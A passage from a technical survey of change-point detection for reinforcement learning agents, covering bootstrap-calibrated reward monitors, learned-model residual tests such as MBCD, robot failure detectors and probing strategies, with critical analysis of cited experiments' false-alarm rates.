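A deployed monitor has to repeat its test as rewards arrive. Greenberg and Mannor ran theirs between 10 and 40 times per episode, so that it could respond to a severe fault before the episode ended. For an unfinished episode, the weights come from the covariance of the steps completed so far. Each time, the monitor tested two stretches of recent data, such as the last 3 episodes and the last 30, and raised an alarm if either p-value was below a threshold. (The p-value here is the share of healthy samples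 with a statistic at least as low.)

These tests overlap heavily, so no standard formula gives their combined false-alarm rate. Greenberg and Mannor find the threshold with a *bootstrap*, meaning that they resample recorded data to imitate new data:

1. Draw whole episodes at random from the reference set, with replacement, and join them into an artificial healthy run.
2. Perform every test that the monitor would perform on a real run of that length, and record the lowest p-value.
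3. Repeat this many times, and set the threshold at the value below which the lowest p-value falls in 5% of the runs.

Drawing whole episodes rather than single rewards preserves the correlations that cause the false alarms, so the method needs no assumption about what happens inside an episode. It also works for any statistic, including CUSUM, and for several statistics at once.

The result is a limit on the chance of a false alarm per run, for example 5% in 50 episodes. If the time to a false alarm is roughly exponentially distributed, this corresponds to an ARL₀ of 50/(−ln 0.95) ≈ 975 episodes.

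The bootstrap assumes that successive episodes are independent. If a robot performs worse on hot days, or one user sends a long series of similar tasks, bad episodes come in clusters. Drawing episodes one at a time breaks up these clusters, so the threshold will be too lenient. An operator who suspects this could resample whole days instead, but would need many more days of baseline data.

The reference sets in the experiments contained 3,000 to 10,000 episodes, but 300 were enough to control the false-alarm rate of single tests for HalfCheetah. A set this small was enough because Greenberg and Mannor first averaged the rewards over blocks of 25 steps, which reduced Σ from 1,000 × 1,000 entries to 40 × 40.

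The operator of an expensive robot may be unable to record even 300 episodes. With fewer, one of the e-processes for bounded rewards described earlier may be a better choice. Each bet should be on a whole episode rather than a single reward, because even a healthy agent's expected next reward may be below the permitted mean after a low reward.

### Results on three simulated tasks

Greenberg and Mannor trained agents for three tasks: balancing a pendulum upright, running in HalfCheetah and walking in Humanoid. They then froze the agents, changed the environment, and ran 100 tests per change, each on a block of 30 or 50 episodes. For comparison they ran three standard tests, all with thresholds from the same bootstrap:

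- The *Mean* test uses the average reward.
- *CUSUM* divides each reward by the standard deviation for its time step and uses k = 0.5.
- *Hotelling's test* looks for a change in the mean vector in any direction, so it spreads its power over improvements and irrelevant patterns as well.

Every test had a false-alarm rate close to the 5% target. The new tests detected an increase in control cost (the penalty for forceful movements) in all 100 blocks, usually within a few episodes. They did the same when noise disturbed the pendulum's motor. The standard tests usually missed these changes, and the Mean test failed to detect even a tripling of the pendulum's control cost.

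The variances explain much of this. In the pendulum task, the variances at different time steps differ by up to five orders of magnitude, so a few noisy steps dominate a plain average. In HalfCheetah, the noisiest steps come late in the episode. For some changes, the three standard tests performed better on the first 100 steps than on ten complete episodes, because the extra data was mostly noise.

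A different version of CUSUM might have done better. The tested version used single rewards with k = 0.5, so its statistic drifts downward unless the mean reward per step falls by more than half a standard deviation, and a small persistent fault may never lower it that much. A CUSUM on the weighted sum s, updated once per episode and tuned to a plausible fault, would avoid this problem, but Greenberg and Mannor did not test one.

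The weighted test failed when Greenberg and Mannor lengthened the pendulum's pole. Some rewards fell, but the heavily weighted ones rose slightly, as in the two-step example, and the partial test did not overcome this either. When they shortened the pole, the tests raised alarms even when the average reward had gone up. They regard these alarms as useful early warning of a changed environment, but an operator who only wants to know whether the agent performs worse would count them as false alarms.

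Their remedy is to run the Mean test, Hotelling's test and the partial test together, using the bootstrap to set a stricter common threshold. The combination was never much worse than the best of the three, and it was the only method that worked acceptably for every change they tried. It is therefore the safest choice for an operator who cannot predict which rewards a fault will affect.

### A reward monitor for agents that are still learning

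Saberi Khomami and Vassileva (2026), in *Online Change-point Detection for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, proposed a reward monitor called Patterns of Past Rewards (PPR). Unlike the methods above, it runs during training. In their experiment, two simulated agents shared a reward. The first saw the colour of a target and sent a message to the second, which had to move to the landmark of that colour. Halfway through the 40,000 short training episodes, Saberi Khomami and Vassileva changed either the landmarks' colours or the rule that determined which landmark was the target.

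PPR processes the total reward of each episode, its *return*, in three stages. It first averages the last eight returns. It then computes a running variance V from the changes in that average:

V = β × (latest change in the average)² + (1 − β) × previous V, with β = 2/3.

V is large after any abrupt movement, whether up or down. The last stage applies KSWIN, a detector that compares the most recent values with a sample of slightly older ones. Its statistic D is the Kolmogorov-Smirnov distance, the largest gap between the two samples' cumulative distributions. It raises an alarm when

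D > √(−log(α)/m),

where m is the number of recent values and α sets the sensitivity. With m = 10 and α = 0.0002, the limit is 0.92. Since D cannot exceed 1, the two samples must hardly overlap.

Saberi Khomami and Vassileva compared PPR with KSWIN on the averaged returns and on the raw returns. There were three runs for each change:

| Detector | Delay, new target rule (episodes) | Delay, new colours (episodes) | Alarms per run in the 20,000 episodes before the change |
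|---|---|---|---|
| PPR | 251 | 262 | 10.7 and 8.3 |
| KSWIN on averaged returns | 104 | 52 | 298 and 300 |
| KSWIN on raw returns | 18,424 (one run of three) | 4,178 (one run of three) | 0 and 0.3 |

They conclude that averaging alone gives faster detection but too many alarms, but the table doesn't show that averaging alone detects anything. Around 300 alarms in 20,000 episodes is one every 67 episodes. If alarms continued at random at that rate, the first one after the change would come about 67 episodes later on average, even if the change had no effect. The reported delays of 52 and 104 episodes lie on either side of 67, and averages of three random waits would often be that far from it.

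The raw-return results may also be due to chance. If both samples contain ten independent values, they separate completely about once in 92,000 comparisons. The six runs produced one alarm in 120,000 episodes before the change, which fits this rate. At this rate, 60,000 episodes after each type of change would produce an alarm by chance about half the time.

Autocorrelation also explains the contrast between one alarm and 300 per run. Neighbouring averages share seven of their eight returns, so the averaged stream moves slowly, and ten recent values can easily all lie above or below the older ones. A limit suited to independent data is then far too low. Resampling episodes from a stable period and averaging them in the same way would have exposed the problem before the experiment.

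PPR itself does better than chance. Its alarms before the change came about every 1,900 episodes in one scenario and 2,400 in the other. Three random waits at those rates would average 251 or 262 episodes or less under 1% of the time. Its performance depends heavily on the settings, however, as these results for the new colours show:

| Returns averaged | β | Delay (episodes) | Average gap between earlier alarms (episodes) |
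|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 2/3 | 262 | 2,400 |
| 5 | 2/3 | 674 | 940 |
| 10 | 2/3 | 1,100 | 2,400 |
| 8 | 1/2 | 142 | 450 |
| 8 | 1 | no detection | no alarms |

Averaging five or ten returns instead of eight makes the delay several times as long. Nothing in the method explains why eight should be so much better than either, and with three runs per setting, some of the difference is probably luck. Saberi Khomami and Vassileva also chose the final settings after comparing these results, which makes the 262 look better than it would in a fresh test.

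Some of the alarms before the change are not false in the usual sense, because agents that are still learning keep changing their own returns. A monitor of a frozen agent does not have this difficulty, so PPR's results are weak evidence of how it would perform after deployment, where it would also have to distinguish a fall in reward from a rise.

### Changes that rewards cannot show

A reward covers only what its designers included. If a delivery robot's reward counts parcels delivered, the reward stream stays the same when the robot begins to pass closer to pedestrians. The stream can also change while the agent behaves exactly as before. In Greenberg and Mannor's control-cost tests, the agents were frozen and only the formula for scoring their movements changed.

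Rare failures barely affect a reward stream, however serious they are. If a fault makes the agent in the running example fail one more task in a thousand, with disastrous results, its success rate drops from 90% to 89.9%. Each task then provides about 8,000 times less information about the drop than it would if the rate fell to 80%. To detect such a fault, the operator must either penalise disasters heavily in the reward or monitor them separately.

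A fall in reward may also come from a change in the situations the agent meets. One way to separate the causes is to compare rewards from the same situation over time. *DARLING* (2026) keeps a reward history for every combination of state, action and step in the episode, and runs a change detector on each. This is feasible only when there are few combinations and the agent visits all of them often enough.

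The agent's own rewards also cannot show that it could now do better. If a road reopens and halves the journey time, a delivery agent that keeps to its old route earns the same rewards as before. *Testing Stationarity and Change Point Detection in Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Shi and colleagues, 2022) describes a test for this kind of change in stored data. The test estimates the *optimal Q-function*, which gives the expected future reward of each action in each state if the agent acts as well as possible afterwards, and uses CUSUM-type statistics to check whether this function has stayed the same over time. In a study of phone messages that encouraged medical interns to exercise, the researchers used the test to select recent data that were still relevant. In some medical specialties, the policies learned from those data led to about 100 more steps per person per day. The method requires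 records of states and actions as well as rewards, with enough attempts at alternative actions.

Finally, a good policy can compensate for a fault, as the hovercraft's controller did for its weak motor, so that rewards fall late or not at all. Hafez, Reid and Nazeri (2026), in *The Informational Cost of Agency*, call this "silent degradation". They disturbed 21 frozen HalfCheetah agents in eight ways, for example by adding noise to their observations, and compared two monitors. One used the rewards, and the other measured how well the agent's observations and actions predicted its next observations. Both raised an alarm when a statistic moved more than three standard deviations from its baseline. The reward monitor detected 44% of the 168 disturbances, with a median delay of 184 time windows, and the other detected 89%, with a median delay of 42.

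The second monitor had an advantage because it used four statistics and raised an alarm if any of them crossed its limit. For independent, normally distributed windows, one statistic crosses three standard deviations by chance about once in 370 windows, and at least one of four independent statistics does so about once in 93. Some of the second monitor's extra detections and speed may therefore come from a higher false-alarm rate. A fair comparison would set both monitors to the same ARL₀, as Greenberg and Mannor's bootstrap does for its tests.

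## State and observation streams: testing against a learned model

A monitor that uses the agent's observations as well as its rewards can detect faults that the policy compensates for, and can often detect other faults before the reward falls. It needs a prediction of what the agent should observe. In residual tests on control systems, engineers derive this prediction from the machine's equations. Where nobody has written such equations, a neural network can learn from recordings of normal operation to predict the next state and reward from the current state and action.

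Suppose a delivery robot moving at 1.0 metres per second receives a command to accelerate. The model predicts a speed of 1.20 at the next step, with a standard deviation of 0.05. With a worn motor, the robot reaches only 1.10, two standard deviations below the prediction. If errors are Gaussian, each such step provides 2²/2 = 2 units of evidence on average, so a CUSUM with h = log 1000 ≈ 6.9 needs about four such steps to raise an alarm. The parcel may still arrive on time, leaving the reward unchanged.

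If the operator also has a model p₁ of the faulty robot, the CUSUM's step is

Zₙ = log(p₁(sₙ₊₁, rₙ | sₙ, aₙ) / p₀(sₙ₊₁, rₙ | sₙ, aₙ)),

where s is the state, a the action and r the reward. The policy does not appear in this formula. The probability of a whole run also includes the probability of each action given the state, but these factors are the same under both models and cancel. Successive states depend on one another, which does no harm because each ratio is conditional on the state before it.

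### From RLCD to MBCD

This method comes from research on agents that keep learning while their environment switches between *contexts*, each a Markov decision process with its own dynamics and rewards. Da Silva, Basso and colleagues (2006) introduced RLCD in *Dealing with Non-Stationary Environments Using Context Detection*. RLCD keeps a separate model of each context, rates how well each one predicts the data, and starts a new model when none predicts well. Hadoux, Beynier and Weng (2014) replaced the rating with a CUSUM-based test in *Sequential Decision-Making under Non-stationary Environments via Sequential Change-point Detection*. Their test has fewer parameters and is easier to tune. Both methods require a finite set of states. *Restarted Bayesian Online Change-point Detection for Non-Stationary Markov Decision Processes* (2023) gives near-optimal bounds on false alarms and detection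 delay for observations that fall into finitely many categories.

*Minimum-Delay Adaptation in Non-Stationary Reinforcement Learning* (Alegre, Bazzan and da Silva, 2021) extended the approach to continuous states. Its algorithm, MBCD, trains five neural networks for each context. Given a state and an action, each network outputs a mean and a variance for every component of the next state and for the reward. MBCD combines the five outputs into one Gaussian, whose variance is the average of the networks' variances plus the variance of their means. The networks' predictions tend to differ more where they have seen little data, so the combined prediction is wider there and an unexpected observation is weaker evidence of a change.

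After each step, MBCD updates one CUSUM for every known context k:

Wₖ = max(0, Wₖ + log(pₖ/p_current)).

Another statistic, W_new, measures the evidence for a context the agent has never encountered. If any of the statistics exceeds h, MBCD switches to the context with the largest statistic and resets all the statistics. If that context is new, MBCD creates new networks and starts training a copy of the current policy.

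The new networks start untrained, so MBCD does not test for changes until their predictions roughly agree. Alegre and colleagues argue that every method needs a warm-up period like this, because no method could handle an environment that changed arbitrarily fast. A change during the warm-up can still go unnoticed, and its data then become part of the new baseline.

For known contexts, the usual bound ARL₀ ≥ e^h holds as long as the model of the current context is correct. A poor model of another context k can only delay a switch to that context.

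### The HalfCheetah and maze experiments

Alegre and colleagues tested MBCD on HalfCheetah with three kinds of change: a headwind, a joint that stopped working or turned the wrong way, and a new target speed. They compared it with two standard learning algorithms that do not detect contexts. When the context was new, MBCD's rewards fell because it had to train a new model. Once contexts began to recur, around step 160,000, it reused its earlier models and performed almost as well as possible. Its statistics usually crossed the threshold of h = 100 within a few steps of a change.

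In a harder test after an initial training period, the context changed every 25 steps. MBCD's total reward stayed close to that of an oracle that switched immediately to the best policy for each context. With a delay of five steps, MBCD would have used the wrong policy a fifth of the time, so it probably made most switches faster than that.

MBCD never identified the headwind as a new context and used the same model with and without it. Alegre and colleagues attribute this to the wind's small effect on the robot's movements. The agent lost little reward as a result, but the monitor would not have alerted an operator who wanted to know about the wind.

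The second environment was a maze in which a particle had to find an invisible goal while the walls or the goal moved. Here h was 1,000. MBCD's rewards stayed high across changes, while the standard algorithms sometimes failed. MBCD also outperformed two *meta-learning* methods, which train on sample contexts beforehand so that they can adapt quickly. It stayed ahead after step 3,000, when the contexts no longer resembled those used for training.

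These experiments measured rewards, which are good evidence that MBCD helps an agent adapt but weaker evidence about false alarms. An agent that switches needlessly may recover after losing little reward.

### What the new-context statistic measures

MBCD has no data from a context it hasn't met, so it has to invent a distribution p_new. It uses a Gaussian with the current model's covariance, centred δ standard deviations away from *the observation itself* in every component. (The printed formula multiplies δ by the variances, but the text describes standard deviations, and only that reading gives a statistic that doesn't depend on the units of measurement.)

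Let zₙ be the squared residual, the sum over all d components of the squared prediction error in standard deviations. The current model's log-density at the observation is C − zₙ/2, where C depends only on the covariance. The log-density under p_new is C − dδ²/2, because the observation always lies exactly δ standard deviations from the centre in each component. The step of W_new is the difference,

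Zₙ = (zₙ − dδ²)/2.

W_new is therefore a CUSUM of squared residuals minus a constant b = dδ², like the CUSUM Murguia and Ruths used for control systems.

For HalfCheetah, d is 18 (17 state components and the reward) and δ is 2, so b is 72. On a healthy robot, z averages 18 if the model is right. Murguia and Ruths advised setting b just above this average, but here b is four times the average. The sum climbs steadily only if a fault adds more than 54 to the mean of z. This takes a shift of 7.3 standard deviations if the fault affects one component, or 1.7 in each if it affects all 18 equally.

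A weak headwind could easily stay below this limit. MBCD would then add the windy data to the default context's records and retrain that context's networks on those records every 250 steps, so the model's predictions would gradually adjust to the wind. A Kalman filter absorbs a sensor bias in much the same way.

The number of components, d, also matters. For W_new with δ = 2, the shift needed in a single component grows with the square root of d and is 17 standard deviations when d = 100. Alegre and colleagues cite a 1987 result by Healy that the delay of a multivariate CUSUM doesn't depend on the dimension of the data, but that result is for a shift in the mean that the operator has specified in advance.

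### A false-alarm rate of 10^−43

Alegre and colleagues chose h = 100 using the bound that the false-alarm rate is at most e^(−h), or roughly 10^−43 per step. The proof requires an alternative distribution that is fixed before the observation arrives. The centre of p_new moves with the observation, so its "density" is equally high wherever the observation falls, and its integral over all possible observations is infinite instead of 1. The likelihood ratio therefore has an infinite mean on a healthy stream, and the proof fails.

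If the model is exactly right, the problem is easy to fix. With δ = 2, e^(0.98Zₙ) has mean 1, so the e-detector argument gives ARL₀ ≥ e^98. The false-alarm rate is then below 3 × 10^−43, nearly as low as intended.

The real difficulty is that MBCD estimates the model from data. Suppose the network predicts the right means but understates the size of its errors. For HalfCheetah with h = 100, the e-detector argument gives the first two rows below and Siegmund's approximation the last two:

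| Actual error divided by predicted error (standard deviations) | Mean of z | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18 | fewer than one in 10^42 steps |
| 1.5 | 40.5 | fewer than one in 10^13 steps |
| 2 | 72 | about one in 90 steps |
| 2.1 | 79 | about one in 25 steps |

A large b therefore protects against moderate errors in the model, but also makes the test miss moderate faults. The protection disappears beyond a factor of two, and raising h from 100 to 1,000 would only delay each false alarm.

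Occasional large errors have a similar effect. A single observation sets off the alarm if z exceeds 272, which happens when one component is about 16 standard deviations from its prediction. Gaussian errors are practically never this large, but a simulated foot catching the ground might produce an error of that size. If the network makes one such mistake in a million healthy steps, the false-alarm rate is at least one in a million, however small e^(−h) is. The operator would do better to set b and h from the monitor's results on held-out healthy episodes, allowing for the limited amount of baseline data.

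### Reducing observations to a score

A camera image contains too many pixel values for a model to predict each one's distribution reliably, and many of the model's errors would concern shadows or background. Monitors therefore usually reduce each observation to a single score, such as the model's prediction error or the disagreement within an ensemble. Another option is to have a neural network compute a shorter vector from each image, called an *embedding*, and use its distance from the embeddings of baseline images as the score. A CUSUM can then accumulate the amount by which scores exceed their healthy average.

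Danesh and Fern (2021), in *Out-of-Distribution Dynamics Detection*, tried this with prediction errors in seven simulated environments, using states of 4 to 28 numbers rather than images. They altered the sensors or the physics partway through each run. Averaged over four kinds of prediction model, the delay before an alarm was only 4.9 to 7.5 steps, but the monitors also raised alarms at 9% to 18% of healthy steps. The rate was 18% in CartPole, where the agent balances a pole on a cart. If those alarms came at random, the next one would arrive after about 5.6 steps on average even without a fault. The measured delays in CartPole were 6.5 and 6.8 steps, so they don't show that the monitors detected the faults. Danesh and Fern concluded that false alarms had to become rarer by orders of magnitude.

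In *Rethinking Out-of-Distribution Detection for Reinforcement Learning*, Nasvytis, Sandbrink and colleagues (2024) criticised earlier detectors for judging each step separately. Their detector, DEXTER+C, computes statistics such as peaks and autocorrelations over the last ten observations, scores how unusual they are, and runs a CUSUM on the scores. They set its threshold from healthy episodes, aiming for a false alarm in 1% of them. As printed, however, the procedure calibrates the threshold on a sum without resets and then applies it to one with resets. The sum with resets is never lower and often higher, so the false-alarm rate rises to about 2%, according to a diffusion approximation.

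They compared DEXTER+C with PEDM+C, a CUSUM on the prediction errors of a learned dynamics model. These are the average detection times in CartPole, where a missed change counts as the full episode of about 200 steps:

| Change | DEXTER+C (steps) | PEDM+C (steps) |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor noise becomes correlated over time | 13–23 | 79–199 |
| Minor change in actions or physics | 42–48 | 76–200 |
| Severe change in actions or physics | 50–200 | 1–3 |

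A learned dynamics model detects severe changes almost at once, because the next state is plainly different from the one it predicted. Correlated noise is harder to detect because it changes the pattern of errors across steps but leaves each error about as large as before, so summing the error sizes reveals little.

A CUSUM can also fail because the healthy scores change during an episode. *OOD-RL-Bench* (Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew, 2026) compared eight detectors on LunarLander, a simulated landing task, using nine kinds of fault that began at step 166 of 500. The first column of results below gives the probability that a score from a faulty run exceeds one from the same part of a healthy run (50% is chance). The second gives the share of healthy scores above a limit set to catch 95% of faulty scores. The delays use each detector's own threshold, and a missed fault counts as 334 steps.

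| Detector | Faulty score higher | Healthy scores over the limit | Mean delay (steps) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned dynamics model (PEDM) | 87% | 38% | 272 |
| Time-series features | 84% | 38% | 49 |
| Ensemble disagreement | 72% | 64% | 132 |
| Distance from the average state | 65% | 74% | 109 |
| CUSUM | 50% | 81% | 146 |

The CUSUM did no better than guessing, probably partly because it subtracted the same reference value throughout the episode, although a craft's readings are different when it is landing than when it is still high above the ground. Even on healthy runs, its later scores tended to be higher than its earlier ones.

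PEDM separated faulty from healthy scores best, but it had the longest detection delay because Mittag and colleagues set its threshold at the highest score in held-out healthy data. Many faulty scores were higher than normal but did not reach that threshold. A CUSUM is designed to accumulate such scores, provided that its reference value follows the healthy average over the episode.

### Failure detectors for robot policies

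Robots that manipulate objects have the same problem, since reaching for a towel and folding it produce different scores. Recent detectors therefore let the threshold vary with the time since the task began. Unlike a long-running monitor, these detectors are meant to stop an attempt that is going wrong, even if the policy itself is no worse than before.

*Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?* (Xu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) presents FAIL-Detect, which learns only from successful attempts. Its best version uses a neural network to convert familiar observations into vectors that look like Gaussian noise, and the score is the squared length of the vector. A conformal method then uses a second set of successful attempts to set the threshold at each time step. If a new attempt succeeds and resembles those in the second set, its score stays below the threshold throughout with probability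 at least 1 − α. FAIL-Detect tests each step separately, so it raises an alarm the first time a score exceeds the threshold.

The best version in each test had an average *balanced accuracy* of about 76% in simulation and 74% on real robots. Balanced accuracy is the mean of the share of failures detected and the share of successful attempts that raise no alarm. At a balanced accuracy of 76%, a detector that gave false alarms in 5% of successful attempts would catch only 57% of failures.

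False alarms became much more common when conditions changed. Xu and colleagues gave a towel-folding robot a crumpled towel and a spill-cleaning robot a towel of a new colour. With thresholds set under the original conditions, some detectors flagged nearly every successful attempt. Many of these successes were slow or jerky, so the alarms had some basis. Even so, the promised limit on false alarms no longer held. Calibrating on successes in the new conditions helped but requires recordings from each new setting. *SAFECAST* (2026) investigates whether deliberately perturbing the training and calibration data can make thresholds more reliable when conditions change.

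Xu and colleagues also tested an earlier detector, STAC, which does accumulate evidence. At each step it samples 256 action plans and measures how much they disagree with the previous step's plans. It adds up the disagreement over the attempt and compares the total with a constant threshold. STAC was the slowest detector in nearly every test and typically raised its alarm after a successful attempt would have finished.

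This slowness comes from the missing reset and the constant threshold. Suppose healthy steps score 1 on average, a normal attempt takes 100 steps, and the threshold is 120. If the robot fails at step 20 and its scores double, the total takes another 50 steps to reach 120. A CUSUM that subtracts 1.5 from each score rises by 0.5 per step after the failure, so it would reach a threshold of 5 in about 10 steps. Whether a threshold that low is practical depends on how noisy the scores are.

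*SAFE* (2025) applies failure detection to vision-language-action models, which control a robot from camera images and written instructions. The detector uses the model's internal features and learns from both successful and failed attempts. One version scores each step between 0 and 1 and adds up the scores without resetting. Its threshold rises over time, which avoids part of STAC's problem, but if an attempt begins unusually well, its low early scores can delay a later alarm. The other version uses a recurrent network, which learns what information to keep from earlier steps.

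On simulated tasks that were not in its training data, SAFE's summing version scored a failed attempt higher than a successful one 78% of the time, and its recurrent version did so 77% of the time. The figure for FAIL-Detect's best score was 71%. On familiar tasks, the simplest embedding distances did almost as well as SAFE, so SAFE's advantage is mainly on new tasks. Its limit on false alarms is less certain on new tasks, because the calibration uses successes on familiar ones.

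These results are hard to compare with the delays in earlier sections. Xu and colleagues measured detection time from the start of the attempt, since they did not know when each failure began, and SAFE's training data record only whether an attempt failed. When time is measured from the start, a detector that raises an alarm before anything has gone wrong would look fast. *FailureSpot* (2026) uses manual, frame-by-frame labels of when the robot first clearly departed from its task, for example by missing an object or getting stuck. These labels make it possible to separate early detections from false alarms. FailureSpot's detector compares the score at each step with a time-varying threshold.

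An operator could combine a time-varying reference with Page's reset. The operator would estimate the average score at each moment from one set of successful attempts, then run a CUSUM on how far new scores exceed that average plus a small allowance. To set the alarm threshold, the operator would find the highest CUSUM value in each attempt from a second set of successes. With 99 attempts in that set, using the 95th smallest of these values as the threshold limits false alarms to 5% of successful attempts, as long as future successes resemble the recorded ones.

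## How the agent's own actions affect detection

An agent's policy cancels out of the likelihood ratio of a transition, but it still determines which states the agent visits and which actions it tries, and therefore how much evidence of a change the monitor receives.

### Information under a policy

Suppose the agent takes action a in state s after the change. The average log-likelihood ratio of the next state s′ is

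KL(s, a) = Σ p₁(s′ | s, a) log(p₁(s′ | s, a)/p₀(s′ | s, a)),

where the sum runs over all possible next states. If an agent with policy π spends a fraction d(s) of its time in state s after the change, the average evidence per step is

I_π = Σ d(s) π(a | s) KL(s, a),

summed over states and actions. This replaces I in the delay law:

detection delay ≈ log(ARL₀)/I_π.

Suppose a delivery agent can take a main road, where 90% of its parcels arrive on time, or a side road, where 80% do. Roadworks then end and the side road improves to 95%, while the main road stays the same. A trip on the main road provides no evidence of this change. A trip on the side road provides

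0.95 log(0.95/0.80) + 0.05 log(0.05/0.20) ≈ 0.094.

An agent that always takes the main road has I_π = 0 and never finds out. If it takes the side road on a fraction ε of trips, I_π is 0.094ε, and evidence of 1,000 to 1 takes about 74/ε trips. Each of these *probes* makes 0.1 more parcels late on average before the change, and each trip of delay afterwards makes 0.05 more late. With one change in 10,000 trips, the losses are roughly:

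| Trips on the side road | Detection delay (trips) | Late parcels due to probing | Late parcels due to delay | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 7,350 | 10 | 368 | 378 |
| 6% | 1,230 | 60 | 61 | 121 |
| 20% | 370 | 200 | 18 | 218 |

The best probing rate is about 6%, where the two losses are equal. This rate and the total loss per trip are both proportional to the square root of the frequency of changes, so if changes become a quarter as frequent, the agent should probe half as often.

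### The two-threshold rule

Probing at a fixed rate ignores what the monitor already suspects. Banerjee, Liu and How (2016), in *Quickest Change Detection Approach to Optimal Control in Markov Decision Processes*, proposed probing only when the evidence is ambiguous. Their rule uses three policies:

- π₀ earns the most reward before the change.
- π₁ earns the most reward after it.
- π_KL takes the action with the largest KL(s, a) in each state.

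The agent follows π₀ while the detection statistic is at or below a lower threshold B, π_KL while it is between B and an upper threshold A, and π₁ once it exceeds A. If the statistic falls back below B, the agent returns to π₀. The statistic can be Shiryaev's, Shiryaev-Roberts or CUSUM.

The usual bound on false alarms still holds when the agent chooses its actions in response to the statistic, because the next likelihood ratio on an unchanged stream has mean 1 whichever action the agent takes.

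π_KL looks only one step ahead, so in general it need not maximise the long-run I_π. An action that reveals a lot now may lead to states where later actions reveal little.

Banerjee and colleagues tested the rule on a simulated warehouse that orders stock each day. Daily demand followed a Poisson distribution with mean 2, then switched to a much higher uniform distribution on a random day, on average about 100 days in. Each unit cost 1 to order and 5 to hold overnight, and each unit of unmet demand cost between 100 and 300.

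The monitor observes the remaining stock but not the demand. If the warehouse starts the day with five units and sells out, demand may have been five or fifteen. A full warehouse gives the most information about demand, but π₀ keeps much less stock because holding it is expensive.

These are the average discounted costs over 1,000 runs. The oracle switches from π₀ to π₁ exactly when the change occurs, and the one-threshold rule follows π₀ until the alarm. The POMDP-type solver treats the current demand distribution as a hidden part of the state and computes an approximate plan.

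| Capacity, penalty per unmet unit | Oracle | One threshold | Two thresholds | POMDP-type solver | I under π₀ | Largest I |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20, 200 | 4,229 | 5,678 | 5,051 | 5,144 | 2.56 | 8.45 |
| 20, 300 | 4,277 | 5,884 | 5,238 | 5,325 | 3.24 | 8.45 |
| 10, 200 | 2,445 | 2,902 | 2,728 | 2,876 | 1.42 | 1.72 |
| 10, 300 | 2,550 | 2,920 | 2,813 | 3,020 | 1.61 | 1.72 |

In the first row, the second threshold removes 43% of the excess cost over the oracle. An exact solution of the hidden-state problem would cost no more than the two-threshold rule, so the solver's higher costs come from its approximations.

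Better information accounts for only part of the saving. In the last row, probing can raise I by only 7%, yet the second threshold removes 29% of the excess cost. This is probably because keeping the warehouse full is also close to the best policy after demand rises, so an agent that suspects a change and fills the warehouse is already meeting the higher demand while it waits for confirmation. The rule would save less if the most informative action were useless after the change.

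The agent in this experiment knew both demand distributions. When the post-change model is unknown, Banerjee and colleagues suggest choosing the action with the largest worst-case divergence over all models that differ from the old one by at least some minimum amount. They did not test this version.

### Switching without probing

In *Controlling a Markov Decision Process with an Abrupt Change*, Dahlin, Bose and Veeravalli (2022) asked when an agent that never probes should switch from π₀ to π₁. If both models are known, the change is equally likely at every step, and the system soon forgets its starting state, the problem reduces to weighing false alarms against delay. The best rule is to switch when the probability that the change has happened reaches a threshold that depends on the current state. For example, if the next observation from a state is likely to be informative, waiting for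 it can be better than switching immediately.

In a small random environment, this rule performed at most 0.7% worse than a controller that could see the change. That environment was favourable because the change swapped the effects of the actions, so it altered the result of whichever action the agent took. In a version of the warehouse problem, the rule performed up to 3.4% worse than such a controller.

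These percentages understate the value of probing. With capacity 10 and a penalty of 200, the excess was 470, about the same as the 457 for Banerjee and colleagues' one-threshold rule. But the total cost was seven times as high, mainly because Dahlin and colleagues barely discounted future costs, so a similar excess was a much smaller percentage of the total.

### Q-learning that restarts after an alarm

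An agent without a model can't calculate likelihood ratios or π_KL. *Reinforcement Learning with an Abrupt Model Change* (Chen, Banerjee and colleagues, 2023) combines a nonparametric CUSUM on rewards with Q-learning, which estimates from experience how much future reward each action in each state will bring. The agent learns a policy, records the mean and standard deviation of its rewards over 100 steps, and starts the CUSUM. After an alarm, it resets its estimates, raises its exploration rate and learns again. A second version adds a lower threshold. When the CUSUM statistic exceeds it, the agent suspends learning and follows a probing policy.

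In a warehouse with room for five units, the probing policy is to keep it full. Chen and colleagues compared the delay under this policy with the delay under the learned one, at false-alarm rates of about 1% or less:

| Mean daily demand, before and after | Delay with a full warehouse (days) | Delay with the learned policy (days) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 | 19 | 175 |
| 2 to 3 | 63 | 344 |
| 4 to 1.8 | 96 | 228 |
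| 3 to 1 | 49 | 165 |

Lost sales explain the first two rows. At the simulation's prices, stocking three units is most profitable when mean demand is two. If demand doubles, average sales with three units in stock rise only from 1.8 to 2.7 a day, because the warehouse keeps selling out. With five units, they rise from 2.0 to 3.6.

In the third row, reward and detection don't conflict, because at a mean demand of four the most profitable policy already keeps the warehouse full. The learned policy must be slower at detection because learning was incomplete or because the agent was still taking random exploratory actions. Chen and colleagues used this case, and a larger warehouse where the same is true, to show that the two-threshold version earns more reward. Those results are weak evidence for probing itself, since the gain may come from suspending the random actions.

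Probing also affects a CUSUM on rewards. At a mean demand of two, a full warehouse earns about 2.6 less per day than one with three units, so in a monitor that looks for a fall in reward, the loss from probing would count as evidence of a fault. The operator therefore needs a separate baseline for the probing policy. A likelihood ratio doesn't need one because it already accounts for the action.

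### Change detection in bandits

The delivery agent's choice of roads is a *multi-armed bandit*, a problem in which an agent repeatedly picks one of K options and sees only that option's reward. The agent's *regret* is the expected reward it loses by not always picking the best option at the time. A good bandit algorithm soon stops trying inferior options, so it has almost no recent data on them. *Detection Augmented Bandit Procedures for Piecewise Stationary MABs* (2025) notes that missing a change adds a lot of regret when a neglected option becomes the best one.

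Liu, Lee and Shroff (2018), in *A Change-Detection based Framework for Piecewise-stationary Multi-Armed Bandit Problem*, addressed this with CUSUM-UCB. UCB stands for *upper confidence bound*, a standard bandit method that favours options with high or uncertain rewards. The algorithm works as follows:

1. With probability α, pick an option at random. Otherwise, pick the one with the highest index x̄ + √(log n/N), where x̄ is the mean of the option's N rewards since its last alarm and n is the sum of N over all options.
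2. Use an option's first M rewards to estimate its baseline mean û.
3. Run a two-sided CUSUM on the deviations of the option's later rewards from û, with ε as the reference value.
4. If either sum reaches h, discard the option's history and return to step 2 for that option.

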